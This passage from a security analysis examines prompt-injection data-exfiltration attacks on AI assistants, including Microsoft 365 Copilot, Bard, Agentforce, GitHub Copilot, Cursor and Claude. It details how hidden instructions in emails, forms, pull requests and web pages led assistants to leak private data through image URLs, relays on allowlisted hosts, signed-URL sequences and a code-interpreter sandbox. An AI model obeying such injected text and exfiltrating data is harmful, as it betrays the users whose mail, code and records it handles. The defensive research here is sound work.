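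The timing fault let the page send a request, but the Content Security Policy still stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server, so Varonis needed a relay. The policy allowed all of Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server, and Bing fetched it in a second request that the policy didn't cover.

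The data stolen in the demonstration was only the subject line of an email, but a subject line can contain a login code that is still valid.

Varonis points out that SearchLeak needed all three of the link, the timing fault and the relay, so it counts as one bypass with three failed assumptions. Microsoft could have stopped this attack by fixing any one of the three.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* overstates the pattern by describing EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as three disclosures in six months, each of which got past the protections from the previous fix. The disclosures were spread over a year, and Reprompt affected a different product from EchoLeak. SearchLeak did get past an earlier fix, since it leaked data through an image in Microsoft 365 Copilot after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak.

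### ReLeak's three exits

The security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, so Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs by the time of the next attack. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three further leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December.

All three began with an email, as EchoLeak had. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot refused direct commands in the email but followed instructions that resembled legitimate requests. Aim Labs had got past the classifier with much the same trick in 2025. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Cato's researchers this time used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. This presumably made it easier to search for small variations on a failed attack.

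In the first of the three exfiltration routes, Copilot put private data into the URL of a markdown image, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. Only this route counts as a bypass of a rendering fix.

The second way to get data out used a saved file. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the company's storage. The attacker's instructions made it save one containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's background software then processed the file and followed the link. In Cato's tests, the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even though nobody had opened the file (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). This disproved the assumption that a saved document sends nothing until someone opens it.

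The third exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato got code to send data directly to an outside server. Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, Microsoft's tools for making custom assistants, offer the same interpreter. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those tools.

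The second and third ways to leak data came with features Microsoft had added to Copilot, and neither depended on how the chat page displayed an answer.

### Was it the same weakness in Bing?

Microsoft had approved Bing as an image source long before anyone reported these leaks. Bing Chat's list of approved sources included the main Bing website in June 2023, and the list that Ravia published in 2025 allowed Bing and all its subdomains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis found that permission still in place in 2026. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in early June that year. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft closed the new leak through Bing on 15 November.

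SearchLeak and ReLeak exploited the same kind of weakness in the same host, Bing. In both attacks, the browser sent a permitted request to Bing, and Bing's servers then contacted an address the attacker had chosen. It is less clear whether the two attacks used the same Bing feature. Antipov calls the ReLeak channel similar to SearchLeak's. Punto Informatico and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) also describe Bing making the outside request, but none of the three sources names the feature.

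Antipov mentions one difference, that SearchLeak needed a click and ReLeak didn't. The click delivered the attacker's instructions to Copilot and had nothing to do with how Bing passed on the data, so it isn't evidence of a different relay. The separate CVE numbers don't show whether the relay was different either, since an incomplete fix can get its own entry, as two of DOMPurify's did in 2026.

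Two explanations fit the published facts. In June, Microsoft may have fixed the timing fault or the handling of links and left Bing's picture search unchanged. That would have stopped SearchLeak but left the relay available to anyone who found another way to get an image onto the page. Alternatively, Microsoft may have blocked such requests to the picture search, and Cato may have found another Bing feature that could also act as a relay.

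The first explanation would mean that Microsoft left a publicly described relay open for about five months. The second would mean that Microsoft was in effect keeping a denylist of dangerous features on an allowlisted host, with the usual risk of missing one. Either way, the June fix did not ensure that requests sent to Bing stayed there.

ReLeak may not have needed the timing fault. Varonis used an HTML image, while Cato's was in markdown, which Copilot displays in its normal answers. If Copilot accepted markdown images from Bing, the image in ReLeak could have stayed on the page.

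### Microsoft's account and Cato's verdict

Microsoft made all the 2025 and 2026 fixes to Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This avoids one problem with the browser filters, where a bypass kept working until users received a new version.

Microsoft also says it knows of no victims of EchoLeak or SearchLeak. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had accessed sensitive user data through EchoLeak, and The Next Web reports a similar statement about SearchLeak. For ReLeak, the summary at the top of Faisal's article attributes the claim that there were no victims to Microsoft, but the body attributes it to Cato.

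These statements are probably more reliable than usual, because any stolen data would have passed through Teams or Bing, and Microsoft may have records of those requests. But outsiders can't check the records, and Microsoft hasn't published how it searched them.

Microsoft's severity ratings are harder to compare. It rates flaws both in words, such as "critical", and with a score out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. EchoLeak scored 9.3 and CoSnitch 8.8. Microsoft called SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives SearchLeak 10 out of 10, but The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US national database. The code interpreter flaw in ReLeak is also rated critical, and Microsoft raised its score from 7.4 to 8.6. Confirmed scores for the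 other two exits weren't available when Cato published.

Faisal quotes Cato's assessment that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial reason to take this view because it sells products that protect companies' use of AI. Ravia ended the 2025 article by saying that Aim Labs had built guardrails against this kind of attack. Varonis also sells security products. These interests don't cast much doubt on the attacks, which Microsoft acknowledged and patched, but they are a reason to treat a general verdict like Cato's with caution.

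The details still mostly support Cato. In ReLeak's image attack, as in EchoLeak, the classifier missed instructions that looked like ordinary requests, and an approved Microsoft host acted as a relay. EchoLeak's third failure, in which the link remover didn't recognise one form of markdown, doesn't appear in the accounts of the later attacks, so Microsoft may have repaired that layer properly. That failure was also the easiest of the three to fix, because markdown has only a few ways to write a link. An email can disguise an instruction in far more ways, and 29 allowlist entries covered many features that Microsoft had built for other purposes.

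The table shows how long each fix took. It uses a range where the sources give only a month, or where Cato's report could have reached Microsoft on any day between 29 July and 20 August.

| Case and product | Failed assumption | Fix | Days from report to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original leak, Bing Chat | Loading an image reveals nothing private | June 2023: policy allowing images from four Bing hosts | 68 |
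| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Injections look different from office emails; the link remover knows every form of link; approved hosts contact nobody else | May 2025: server-side changes, including removal of the missed link form from outside content | 90–150 |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | The user wrote the prompt in a link | January 2026: details not published | 123–166 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user wrote the prompt in a link; nothing loads before the sanitizer runs; a request to Bing stays with Bing | June 2026: server-side, details not published | Report date not published |
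| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | The user wrote the prompt in a link; a web page can't write to Copilot's memory | August 2026: server-side, details not published | About 220–260 |
| ReLeak code interpreter, Microsoft 365 Copilot | The sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 |
| ReLeak generated files, Microsoft 365 Copilot | A saved file sends nothing until someone opens it | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 |
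| ReLeak image, Microsoft 365 Copilot | A request to Bing stays with Bing | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 |

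## Why did allowlists in other AI products still let data out?

Allowlists in other AI products failed mainly because vendors approved destinations by name without making sure data sent there would stay there. Google, Superhuman, Salesforce and GitHub all stopped the browser from loading images from unknown servers, but researchers got private data out through addresses each company had approved. Two other cases differ slightly. In some coding assistants, a diagram tool could load images from anywhere. Anthropic's rule for its assistant Claude let an outsider's web page add to the addresses Claude could visit.

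Only one of these vendors, the maker of the code editor Cursor, clearly issued a fix that researchers then bypassed. Most of the others already had their rules when researchers first looked, so these cases better show how allowlists fail than how patches fail.

### Permitted hosts that store outsiders' data

In September 2023, soon after Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive, Rehberger found that Bard would follow instructions in a document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* points out that an attacker can share a Google Doc with a victim without the victim's consent.

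Bard displayed markdown images, but its Content Security Policy blocked any from Rehberger's own server. However, the policy allowed every subdomain of two Google domains, and Google lets customers run code on some of these through Apps Script, a service for automating office work. Rehberger used Apps Script to write a small program that saved any data sent with a request. Because the program ran on an allowed Google domain, the policy did not stop the browser from sending data to it.

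Google confirmed a fix on 19 October 2023, 30 days after the report, when Rehberger asked for an update. The allowlist policy hadn't changed and images still loaded, so Rehberger inferred that Google had added a filter to block image addresses containing data. Nobody appears to have published a bypass of that fix. Checkmarx, a software security company, credits the image-blocking sanitizer in Gemini, Google's later product, with preventing automatic leaks like EchoLeak.

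Google owned the hosts that Bard trusted, but Superhuman, an email application, trusted a host owned by another company. Its policy allowed images from the Google Docs host, which also serves Google Forms, a survey service. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (2026) describes how a malicious email, which the user didn't need to open, made the assistant send text from other emails to an attacker's form. Google Forms can record an answer contained in the address of an ordinary request, such as a request for an image, and the form's owner can then read it. Superhuman had assumed that loading an image only reads from a server. One response from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

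PromptArmor reported the problem on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released patches between 9 December and 11 January. PromptArmor praises the quick response but doesn't say whether Superhuman removed the Google host from its allowlist. PromptArmor reported further findings on 5 January but doesn't say whether any of them bypassed the December patches.

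Willison also blames the allowlist entry for that host. Google Forms was working as intended, and other vendors could run into the same problem. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex could leak a user's emails to a Google Form through an image. This was the same problem in another product, not a bypass of Superhuman's fix. OpenAI has since fixed it.

ChatGPT's allowlist failed for much the same reason, since it included domains whose logs outsiders could read. In each case, the vendor approved a host because of who ran it, but outsiders could also use the host to collect data.

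### A permitted domain that changed hands

Salesforce made a simpler mistake. It left a domain on its allowlist after the domain's registration had expired, so anyone could buy it.

The leak, called ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their websites for prospective customers, or "leads", and whatever people type goes into the company's records. An attacker could fill in the form with instructions that an agent would later read. When an employee asked about that lead, the instructions made the agent put other leads' email addresses into the URL of an image.

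Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from requesting that image from an outsider's server. But the security company Noma noticed the expired domain, and Willison says its researchers registered it and received the data in their own logs. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma calling the domain "a trusted exfiltration channel". SecurityWeek says the attack had a good chance of going unnoticed because the data went to a trusted domain.

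The policy depended on each listed domain keeping the same owner. Salesforce may have been right to trust this domain when it wrote the list, but a review at that time wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the entry became dangerous later without anyone editing it.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, according to Nudge Security's timeline. Salesforce took back the domain and, as Willison reports, audited and corrected its policy. It also added a second allowlist, Trusted URLs, for the agent's output. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce's web application now removes any link or image address that isn't marked as trusted and shows a notice in its place.

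The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the new list will ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated". The list can ensure only that every link goes to a listed domain, so it could fail in the same way if another of those domains expired. Noma says the new controls are also meant to keep the trusted domains properly maintained, which is probably the more important part of the fix. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* passes on advice that customers check existing leads for unusual submissions, since a malicious one would stay in the records after the patch.

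It isn't clear whether anyone has bypassed the new list. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another leak from Agentforce that involved public forms, and Salesforce patched it. The summary in the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) doesn't say how the data got out, so there is no good reason to count this leak as a bypass of Trusted URLs.

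### A permitted proxy that forwards requests

The code-hosting service GitHub dealt with the image leak twice in its assistant Copilot Chat. The first time, in June 2024, the leak was in the version for the code editor VS Code. Willison reports that GitHub stopped that version from loading markdown images from untrusted domains.

A year later, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a leak in the version of Copilot on GitHub's website. In *CamoLeak*, Mayraz explains that the attacker put instructions in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), using a GitHub feature that hides comments. Copilot read the hidden text whenever someone asked about the pull request. It had that person's permissions, so it could also read their private projects.

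GitHub's Content Security Policy allowed images only from domains that GitHub owned. But programmers often want their project pages to show images hosted elsewhere, so GitHub runs a proxy called Camo, which fetches those images for the browser.

1. When someone publishes text on GitHub, GitHub looks for images with outside addresses.
2. It replaces each address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature, which only GitHub can produce.
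3. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature and refuses the request if it is invalid.
4. If the signature is valid, Camo fetches the picture from the original server and passes it to the browser.

Camo's signed addresses were a better defence than a plain list of hosts. Copilot couldn't put private text into a Camo address, because it couldn't sign the new address. But GitHub would sign harmless addresses for anyone, so an attacker could collect them in advance. Mayraz used a different signed address for each character, and the order in which Copilot displayed the images spelled out the private text.

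The choice of which signed address to request can reveal data, even though each address on its own reveals nothing. GitHub had in effect assumed that these requests were safe. Rehberger had already found the same weakness in ChatGPT's image check in 2023, and Radware used it again in ZombieAgent. The weakness mattered in GitHub's case because Camo contacts the original server, which may belong to the attacker. Bing relayed requests for Microsoft's Copilot in much the same way, though Camo was stricter about which addresses it would fetch.

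SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Mayraz used the leak to obtain the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project, and also had Copilot search private code for access keys. Legit Security rates the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.6 out of 10.

By 14 August 2025, GitHub had turned off all image rendering in Copilot Chat, rather than narrow the allowlist or try to recognise suspicious series of images. The change doesn't affect links, but it is the clearest removal of a capability among these cases, and nobody appears to have published a way around it.

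The 2024 fix relied on trusted domains, but CamoLeak showed that an image from a trusted domain can still leak data. CamoLeak didn't bypass the 2024 fix itself, because that fix was for a different version of the product.

### Diagrams that load images

In the cases so far, the vendor's allowlist applied to the image that leaked the data. But many coding assistants have a second renderer for Mermaid, a notation for writing diagrams as text. These diagrams can also contain images, and code that looks for markdown images may miss them because Mermaid uses a different notation.

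In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this and other weaknesses in eight coding agents, AI assistants that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They gave each agent test prompts and recorded the messages between it and its model. They also read the code of the open-source agents and reverse-engineered others. For at least two agents, part of the code was on the vendor's servers, so the researchers could only observe how that part behaved.

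In one of the agents, which the researchers call A2, a Mermaid diagram in the model's output could load an image from any server without the user's approval. A2 could also read files outside the current project without approval, so the researchers could combine the two flaws to steal an access key from elsewhere on the computer.

The study reports 15 security issues. Without the user's approval, the researchers could run commands of their choice in five agents and steal files from anywhere on the computer in four. Only one of the 15 issues involved rendering, so these totals are of little use for judging it. Most of the others concerned commands, files and the agents' systems for asking permission. Lee and colleagues don't name the agents, but they note that A2's vendor already knew about the diagram leak and had patched it.

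Rehberger found the same kind of leak in Cursor, an AI code editor. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* notes that a diagram appears all at once, so the user cannot see the private data as the model writes it. Rehberger reported the leak on 30 June 2025. Cursor resolved it a week later and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. *CVE-2025-54132* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the public record of the flaw to 1 August.

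NIST's *CVE-2025-61589*, a record in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that researchers found "additional bypasses not covered in the initial fix". The bypasses affected versions up to 1.6, and Cursor fixed them in 1.7. The record was published on 3 October, so the whole cycle took about two months.

NIST doesn't say what either fix changed. The first evidently blocked some ways of putting an image in a diagram but missed others, which is how denylists usually fail. A single rule for every request from the chat window would have applied no matter how the image got onto the page.

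Neither account says Cursor had an allowlist for ordinary images, so this case shows a gap in coverage rather than a fault in a list. Superhuman is a better example of a company that protected one product and not another. Its email application had a Content Security Policy, but PromptArmor found that its newer assistant, Superhuman Go, would load an image straight from an attacker's server, so the attacker didn't need a Google Form there.

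### Addresses supplied by an outsider's page

Anthropic tried a different kind of rule for the tool Claude uses to open web pages, based on where an address came from instead of whether Anthropic trusts the site. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, said in early 2026 that Claude could not construct addresses itself and could open only those that the user had provided or that had appeared in the results of an earlier search or page fetch.

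Like ChatGPT's rule against altering addresses, this rule keeps private text out of an address without relying on the model to recognise malicious instructions. Willison praised it when the tool came out in September 2025, but warned that many applications mix untrusted text into the user's message, so the rule would allow any address in that text.

Anthropic warned in the guide that the rule left "residual risk" and suggested that developers worried about leaks turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches, or allow only known domains. The tool had no fetch limit by default.

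*The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, reports that on 9 July 2026 Ayush Paul published an attack that got past the rule. Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop that persuaded Claude to follow a series of links, each standing for a letter. Claude could remember the user's earlier conversations, and the links it chose spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The rule allowed each address because it came from a page Claude had already opened.

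The rule had two weaknesses. Like GitHub's signatures, it kept private text out of the address, but the choice of address could still leak that text. It also let outsiders add permitted addresses by publishing a page with links. Anthropic's guide had openly named fetched pages as a permitted source, so this second weakness was not a coding error.

Willison (2026) says that Anthropic paid no reward because it had already found the problem. Anthropic fixed the tool by no longer letting Claude open links in fetched pages. This removed one source of addresses from the allowlist, and presumably made it harder for Claude to browse a site without help. No later bypass seems to be on record.

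dyb argues that Anthropic closed one channel without removing the condition behind it, because even a request that only reads a page tells the server which page the reader wanted. That is a fair description of what remains, but it understates the fix. An outsider's page can no longer supply the whole set of links for Claude to choose from.

### Destinations that can't pass data on

The table classifies the failures by the assumption behind each one. The dates are those of the fixes.

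| Product | Failed assumption | Vendor's change | Later bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, October 2023 | Only Google's own programs answer requests to Google's hosts | Apparently added a filter; list unchanged | None known |
| GitHub Copilot Chat on the website, August 2025 | A request for a signed address reveals nothing | Removed image rendering | None known |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A listed domain keeps the same owner | Recovered the domain, corrected the list and added a second one for the agent's output | Unclear; another leak in April 2026 |
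| Cursor, July and October 2025 | The first fix covered every way of putting an image in a diagram | Two fixes, details not given | Yes, fixed in version 1.7 |
| Superhuman Mail, December 2025 to January 2026 | Loading an image only reads from the host | Disabled features, then patched them; changes to the list not stated | None known |
| Claude's web-fetching tool, July 2026 | An address that Claude didn't write can't carry private data | Narrowed the list by removing one source of addresses | None known |

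In most of these cases, a permitted destination gave an outsider access to the data. Apps Script and Google Forms stored it where the outsider could read it, Camo forwarded requests to the outsider's server, and an outsider could register the expired Salesforce domain. An allowlist can therefore prevent a leak only if no permitted destination can pass data to an outsider.

This is a stricter test than whether a host is reputable or secure. Google's services and Camo were reputable and secure, and they worked as designed. The test also has to cover everything on the host, including services the vendor has never used. A vendor that permits a whole domain to load images also permits the forms, scripts and redirects there, along with anything the owner adds later. A host's result can also change over time, as Salesforce found.

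Anthropic couldn't apply this test, because Claude is supposed to visit sites that belong to strangers. Anthropic instead limited what a request could contain, as OpenAI later did with its web index. Both rules slow a leak but may not stop it.

Even a perfect allowlist of destinations has to apply to every part of the product that can make a request to prevent leaks. An allowlist for markdown images would not have protected Cursor's users if it didn't also apply to diagrams.

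Willison, writing about Claude's tool in 2025, called finding domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition". It is easiest for a product that only has to show its own icons and charts, because the vendor can put them on a host that serves fixed files, forwards nothing and keeps its logs private. A product that shows pictures from anywhere on the web can't do this unless the vendor saved a copy of each picture before the conversation began. Otherwise, somebody else's server has to supply it.

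## How far does the comparison with web filters hold?

The comparison holds well for the part of an AI product that displays the answer, but badly for the model that writes it. Browsers handle an image address in a chat window as they would on any other web page, so sanitizers and host lists fail there for the same reasons. But web developers could fix an XSS flaw by keeping untrusted text separate from code, and nobody has found a reliable equivalent for a language model. AI vendors do have some advantages over browser makers, because they control the whole page and can often do without the feature that leaks data.

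### What the two problems share

In both cases, an outsider's text ends up in a page the user trusts, and the browser acts on that text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to several entries in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, including those for XSS and SQL injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) finds that XSS in applications with a language model still comes from displaying untrusted content unsafely.

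Defenses for AI output have also failed in the same ways as browser filters. Cursor's first diagram fix missed some ways of loading an image, Microsoft's link remover and renderer parsed the same markdown differently, and ChatGPT's HTML preview added a way for data to leave that the existing rules didn't cover.

### One ordinary request is enough

Defenders against XSS can look for something fairly distinctive, a stranger's script, which most websites have no reason to include in a page. A rendering leak needs only an image request, and images are a normal part of many answers. The request is harmful because of the private text in its address or because of who can read it when it arrives.

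The attacker also gains less from an image request than from a script. A script can do almost anything the user can do on that site, such as sending friend requests from MySpace members' accounts. An image request can only send out data that the model has already put into it. That is still serious when the assistant has access to a mailbox, but the image can't send emails or change a password.

This difference makes blocking outgoing data more promising. Bates and his co-authors rejected that defence for browsers because a script can send data out through the trusted website itself. In a rendering leak, the attacker has no script in the page and can use only the requests that the renderer allows. Bing and Teams gave attackers a similar route through a trusted service, but Microsoft could close those routes by permitting fewer hosts, whereas a website has to allow requests to itself.

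### The model writes the answer

Old browser filters matched the request against the page, which is even less reliable when a model sits between the two. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* explains that the model can generate, decode or transform the dangerous markup, so the attacker's message doesn't have to contain it in recognisable form. The application therefore has to check the model's answer itself.

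An attacker can also put the same instruction in different words. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form about 10²⁵⁰ sequences. No denylist could cover them all, but that number exaggerates the difficulty because nearly all of the sequences are gibberish. In two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct attacks achieved their goal. Attacks that work tend to reuse a few strategies, so a classifier that learned those strategies could catch wording it had never seen, which a list of forbidden phrases can't do.

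Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare prompt injection with three older kinds of injection, including script injection, and find that only prompt injection has unpredictable outcomes. One failed retest can therefore be weak evidence that a fix works. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that worked in half of its tests. Even if OpenAI had changed nothing, a researcher who retried that attack once would have had a 50% chance of seeing it fail. Five failures in a row would be better evidence, since that would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

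Fixes to the display are easier to test. Apart from timing faults like the one in SearchLeak, a renderer treats the same text the same way every time, so a researcher can test it with a fixed answer, without running the model.

### The NCSC's argument about instructions and data

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field, such as a search box, and the database runs them. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the application separates the user's text from the command so that the database never runs that text.

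David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, says that the remedies for XSS and several other old flaws all work by enforcing a separation between instructions and data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but they are adding a distinction that the technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

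David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he thinks that with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He specifically warns against filters that block known bad phrases.

David C rejects SQL injection as a guide to the remedy, but he fears that a careless AI industry will repeat its history. SQL injection became widespread because companies built databases into their websites before they had learned to protect them, and it took about a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

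Most specialists seem to agree with him. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that it can be contained but not, in practice, solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader commented on the post that the paper Schneier linked to doesn't prove this, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, because the NCSC's argument is about current models and doesn't rule out a better design.

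Experiments also suggest that labels don't work well for current models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes a passage to. In one conversation, they gave a passage its correct label, then no label, then a wrong one. The classifier's average estimate of the passage's source stayed between 83% and 85% throughout, because the model was relying on the style of the writing. They also looked at 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least confused about the source of the text, and 70% of the time when it was most confused.

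### Testing HTML escaping on prompts

Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested a web remedy, character escaping, directly on models. Handlebars is a template system for web pages, and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for AI applications, also supports it for writing prompts. When Handlebars inserts text into a template, it escapes angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters by default, but developers can choose to insert the text unescaped.

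Escaping might protect a prompt because many applications use markers to show where the developer's instructions stop and other text begins. An attacker can imitate those markers so that part of a document looks like a new instruction from the developer. Rashidi's study covered seven families of attack. Six imitated different styles of marker, and the seventh was a control that gave a plain instruction with no marker.

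Before running any model, Rashidi checked which markers survived escaping. In three families every marker used angle brackets, and escaping broke them all. Escaping had no effect on two other families, which used markdown headings and speakers' names followed by colons. The sixth family mixed angle brackets with square ones, and a third of its markers survived.

Rashidi then tried each family, raw and escaped, in 16 scenarios such as summarising a document or sorting email. One attack was an instruction to drop the task and print a chosen word. The other was an instruction to reveal a secret that the developer had told the model to protect. The study used four models, three repetitions and some harmless controls, for a total of 5,760 trials, and cost $1.63 to run. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

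| Model | Task hijacked, raw | Task hijacked, escaped | Secret leaked, raw | Secret leaked, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping made a statistically significant difference in only two cases, the hijacking of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of GPT-4o mini. The results for GPT-4o mini show why the averages changed so little. Escaping cut the success rate of one angle-bracket family from 56% to 12%, but the family with names and colons succeeded every time, with or without escaping.

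The most informative part of the study is the control, in which a plain instruction hijacked GPT-4o mini in 88% of raw trials and 90% of escaped ones. Escaping a few special characters is enough to make untrusted text safe in a browser, because a browser never runs ordinary English as code. But a model may follow an instruction in ordinary English, which has no special characters to escape.

The success rates are weak evidence about current products. All four models are small, most were old by mid-2026, and Rashidi tested only one template system. Rashidi also sent each prompt as a single ordinary message, in which the markers were just text. Software that treats such markers as real control signals would probably benefit more from escaping. Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on, since it has no downside, but not relying on it.

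### What training can do

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the attacks with or without escaping, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of slot. Newer models have also resisted attacks. In July 2026, The Decoder reported Anthropic's finding that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. On another benchmark, which Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

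The makers of browser filters had to describe each attack precisely enough for a program to match it, while training seems to help a model resist attacks that its developers didn't describe. Ye and colleagues, however, think current defences mostly memorise known patterns. They cite studies in which skilled people nearly always broke through the defences of models with near-perfect test scores.

A low failure rate can also cause a lot of harm at scale. On the same benchmark, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate applied to real email, an attacker who wrote to 10,000 people would fool about 20 of their assistants.

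Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of an assistant running an earlier Claude model. He takes this as a sign that training works, but he still wouldn't use such a system where one successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### What AI vendors can do that browser makers couldn't

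Most AI vendors can change their product for everyone at once. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, customers didn't have to do anything, as Abdullahi reported in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Superhuman switched off its vulnerable features within one working day. A fix to Internet Explorer's filter took months to reach users, and an XSS flaw in a website remains until the site's owner repairs it.

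But fast delivery doesn't help a vendor that has no fix to deliver. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch. Willison also describes hidden instructions that could spread from one Word document to another through Copilot. Microsoft still had no fix for that whole class of attack when the researcher published the problem, after giving the company 144 days. Vendors have released patches within days mainly when they could turn something off.

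Control of the display is probably a bigger advantage. Browser makers were trying to protect pages that other people had written, and they couldn't tell which scripts the owners wanted. The vendor of a chat application writes the page, knows which part came from the model, and can treat that whole part as untrusted. A stricter renderer might spoil some answers, but the vendor doesn't have millions of old websites to keep working.

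Chat vendors can also give up more functionality. Few modern websites could work without scripts, but most chat answers are useful without images from unknown servers. GitHub stopped displaying images in Copilot Chat, an option browser makers never had for JavaScript.

These advantages shrink when the answer appears outside the vendor's own page. A messaging app may fetch a link preview, and a company that builds on someone else's model has to secure its own display.

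### The case that the comparison misleads

The best argument against the comparison is that prompt injection now relies less on code-like text and more on deception. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist persuades someone to do something harmful. In its example, an email reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and says the assistant has permission to send an employee's details. The email contains no suspicious string, so a filter would have to work out that it is untrue, often without the information needed.

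On this view, experience with web filters is harmful because it encourages developers to keep looking for the right pattern or encoding. A better model would be a company that limits the refunds its customer service staff can give. The company expects some customers to deceive the staff, and the limit keeps the losses small.

Brodt and colleagues argue that the comparison with SQL injection also understates the harm. Injected instructions can stay in an assistant's memory, spread to other systems and trigger any tool the application has, so they behave more like malware than like a bad database query. A vendor that perfectly fixed how its application displays images and links would still be exposed to these risks.

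These are good reasons not to expect a web-style cure for prompt injection. They are much weaker objections to comparing how data gets out, because even if a lie led the model to write an address, the browser still has to request it. OpenAI combines its social-engineering approach with source-sink analysis, an established security method that traces untrusted text from where it enters a system to where it could do harm. Its check on outgoing addresses is a defence of that kind. Brodt and colleagues also find that prompt injection shares important traits with script injection, the family of attacks that includes XSS.

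### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about lists and renderers apply to AI products unchanged, because browsers and servers behave the same way whether a person or a model wrote the page. A denylist of dangerous markup falls behind when the product gains new features, a check is unreliable if it parses text differently from the renderer, and a permitted host is safe only if everything it does with a request is safe. Escaping also works here, since a chat page that displays the whole answer as plain text won't load an image from it.

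Approving individual items instead of whole hosts improves security in AI products, but less than it does on the web. When a website approves each script with a one-time token, an attacker usually gains nothing from knowing which approved script ran. In an AI product, the choice of approved addresses can spell out private text, as it did with GitHub's signed addresses, so the vendor needs another defense to stop the leak.

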